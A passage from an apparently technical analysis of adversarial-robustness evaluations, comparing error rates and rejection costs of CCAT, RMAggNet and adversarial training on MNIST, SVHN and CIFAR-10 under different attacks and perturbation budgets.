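Chen and colleagues instead tried to raise the confidence in each of the nine wrong classes in turn, which took at least 135 runs per digit, each of 200 steps. They also ran AutoAttack.

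The studies also trained different networks and counted errors differently. Stutz and colleagues used a ResNet-20 for CCAT on MNIST, while Chen and colleagues used the simpler LeNet. Only Chen and colleagues counted rejected clean digits as errors, and these could account for up to 1.8 points of CCAT's 16.8%.

Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. With Chen and colleagues' 1,000 test images, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points for the 16.8% figure and 1.7 points for the 8.4% figure. If Fentham and colleagues found no errors in about 1,000 digits, the true error rate under their attack is probably below 0.3%.

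Tramèr's theorem gives a separate reason to doubt CCAT's lowest error rates. In Fentham and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, CCAT with a threshold of 0.3 classified 75.1% of clean images correctly and got 2.5% wrong under an open-box L∞ attack of 0.10. If no attack could do better, its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 72.6%. The theorem would then imply that an inefficient classifier could get at least 72.6% right at 0.05, or about 13/255. The strong classifier in Tramèr's survey reached 44% at that budget. Chen and colleagues measured only 8.8% robust accuracy with detection for CCAT at 16/255, a budget well below 0.10.

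The stronger attacks also change the totals in the worked example. If CCAT got 16.8% of the strongly attacked digits wrong and rejected the rest, its loss on each would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. With eight weak attacks and two strong ones, its total would then be 2.67, which is higher than RMAggNet's 2.45 at EC 1. With five of each, it would be 3.07, still lower than RMAggNet's best total of 3.96. These figures adjust only CCAT's losses, though a stronger attack would probably raise RMAggNet's too.

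A comparison within Chen and colleagues' study is fairer, since they attacked all their networks in similar ways. An attacker can make CCAT reject almost any image it doesn't misclassify, so its loss is about e + (1 − e)c, where e is the share of images it accepts but misclassifies. The loss of adversarial training without rejection is its error rate. The table compares the two at the training budget. The ranges for CCAT allow for the clean images it rejects.

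| Dataset | Adversarial training without rejection, wrong | CCAT, accepted and wrong | CCAT is cheaper only if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.3% | 15.0% to 16.8% | 0.004 at most |
| SVHN | 54.9% | 47.0% to 54.7% | 0.15 at most |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 63.2% to 72.3% | never |

At the budget used in training, CCAT's rejections therefore rarely prevent enough errors to justify their cost. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, however, the adversarially trained network gets every digit wrong, while CCAT's error is at most 24.5%, so CCAT has the lower cost at any c below 1. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, doubling the budget makes both networks fail on most images. Even on the reading most favourable to CCAT, it has the lower cost only if c is below 0.12 on SVHN and 0.40 on CIFAR-10.

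RMAggNet does worse than adversarial training without rejection on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.30, even if rejections carry no penalty. At every EC setting, it misclassified at least 41.1% of digits and classified at most 2.1% correctly, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 15.3%. It is less clear which does better at 0.10, because RMAggNet's error at EC 3 is at least 7.3% and the adversarially trained network's should be no higher than its 15.3% at 0.30. Deciding between them would require testing both networks on the same digits, with an attack adapted to each.
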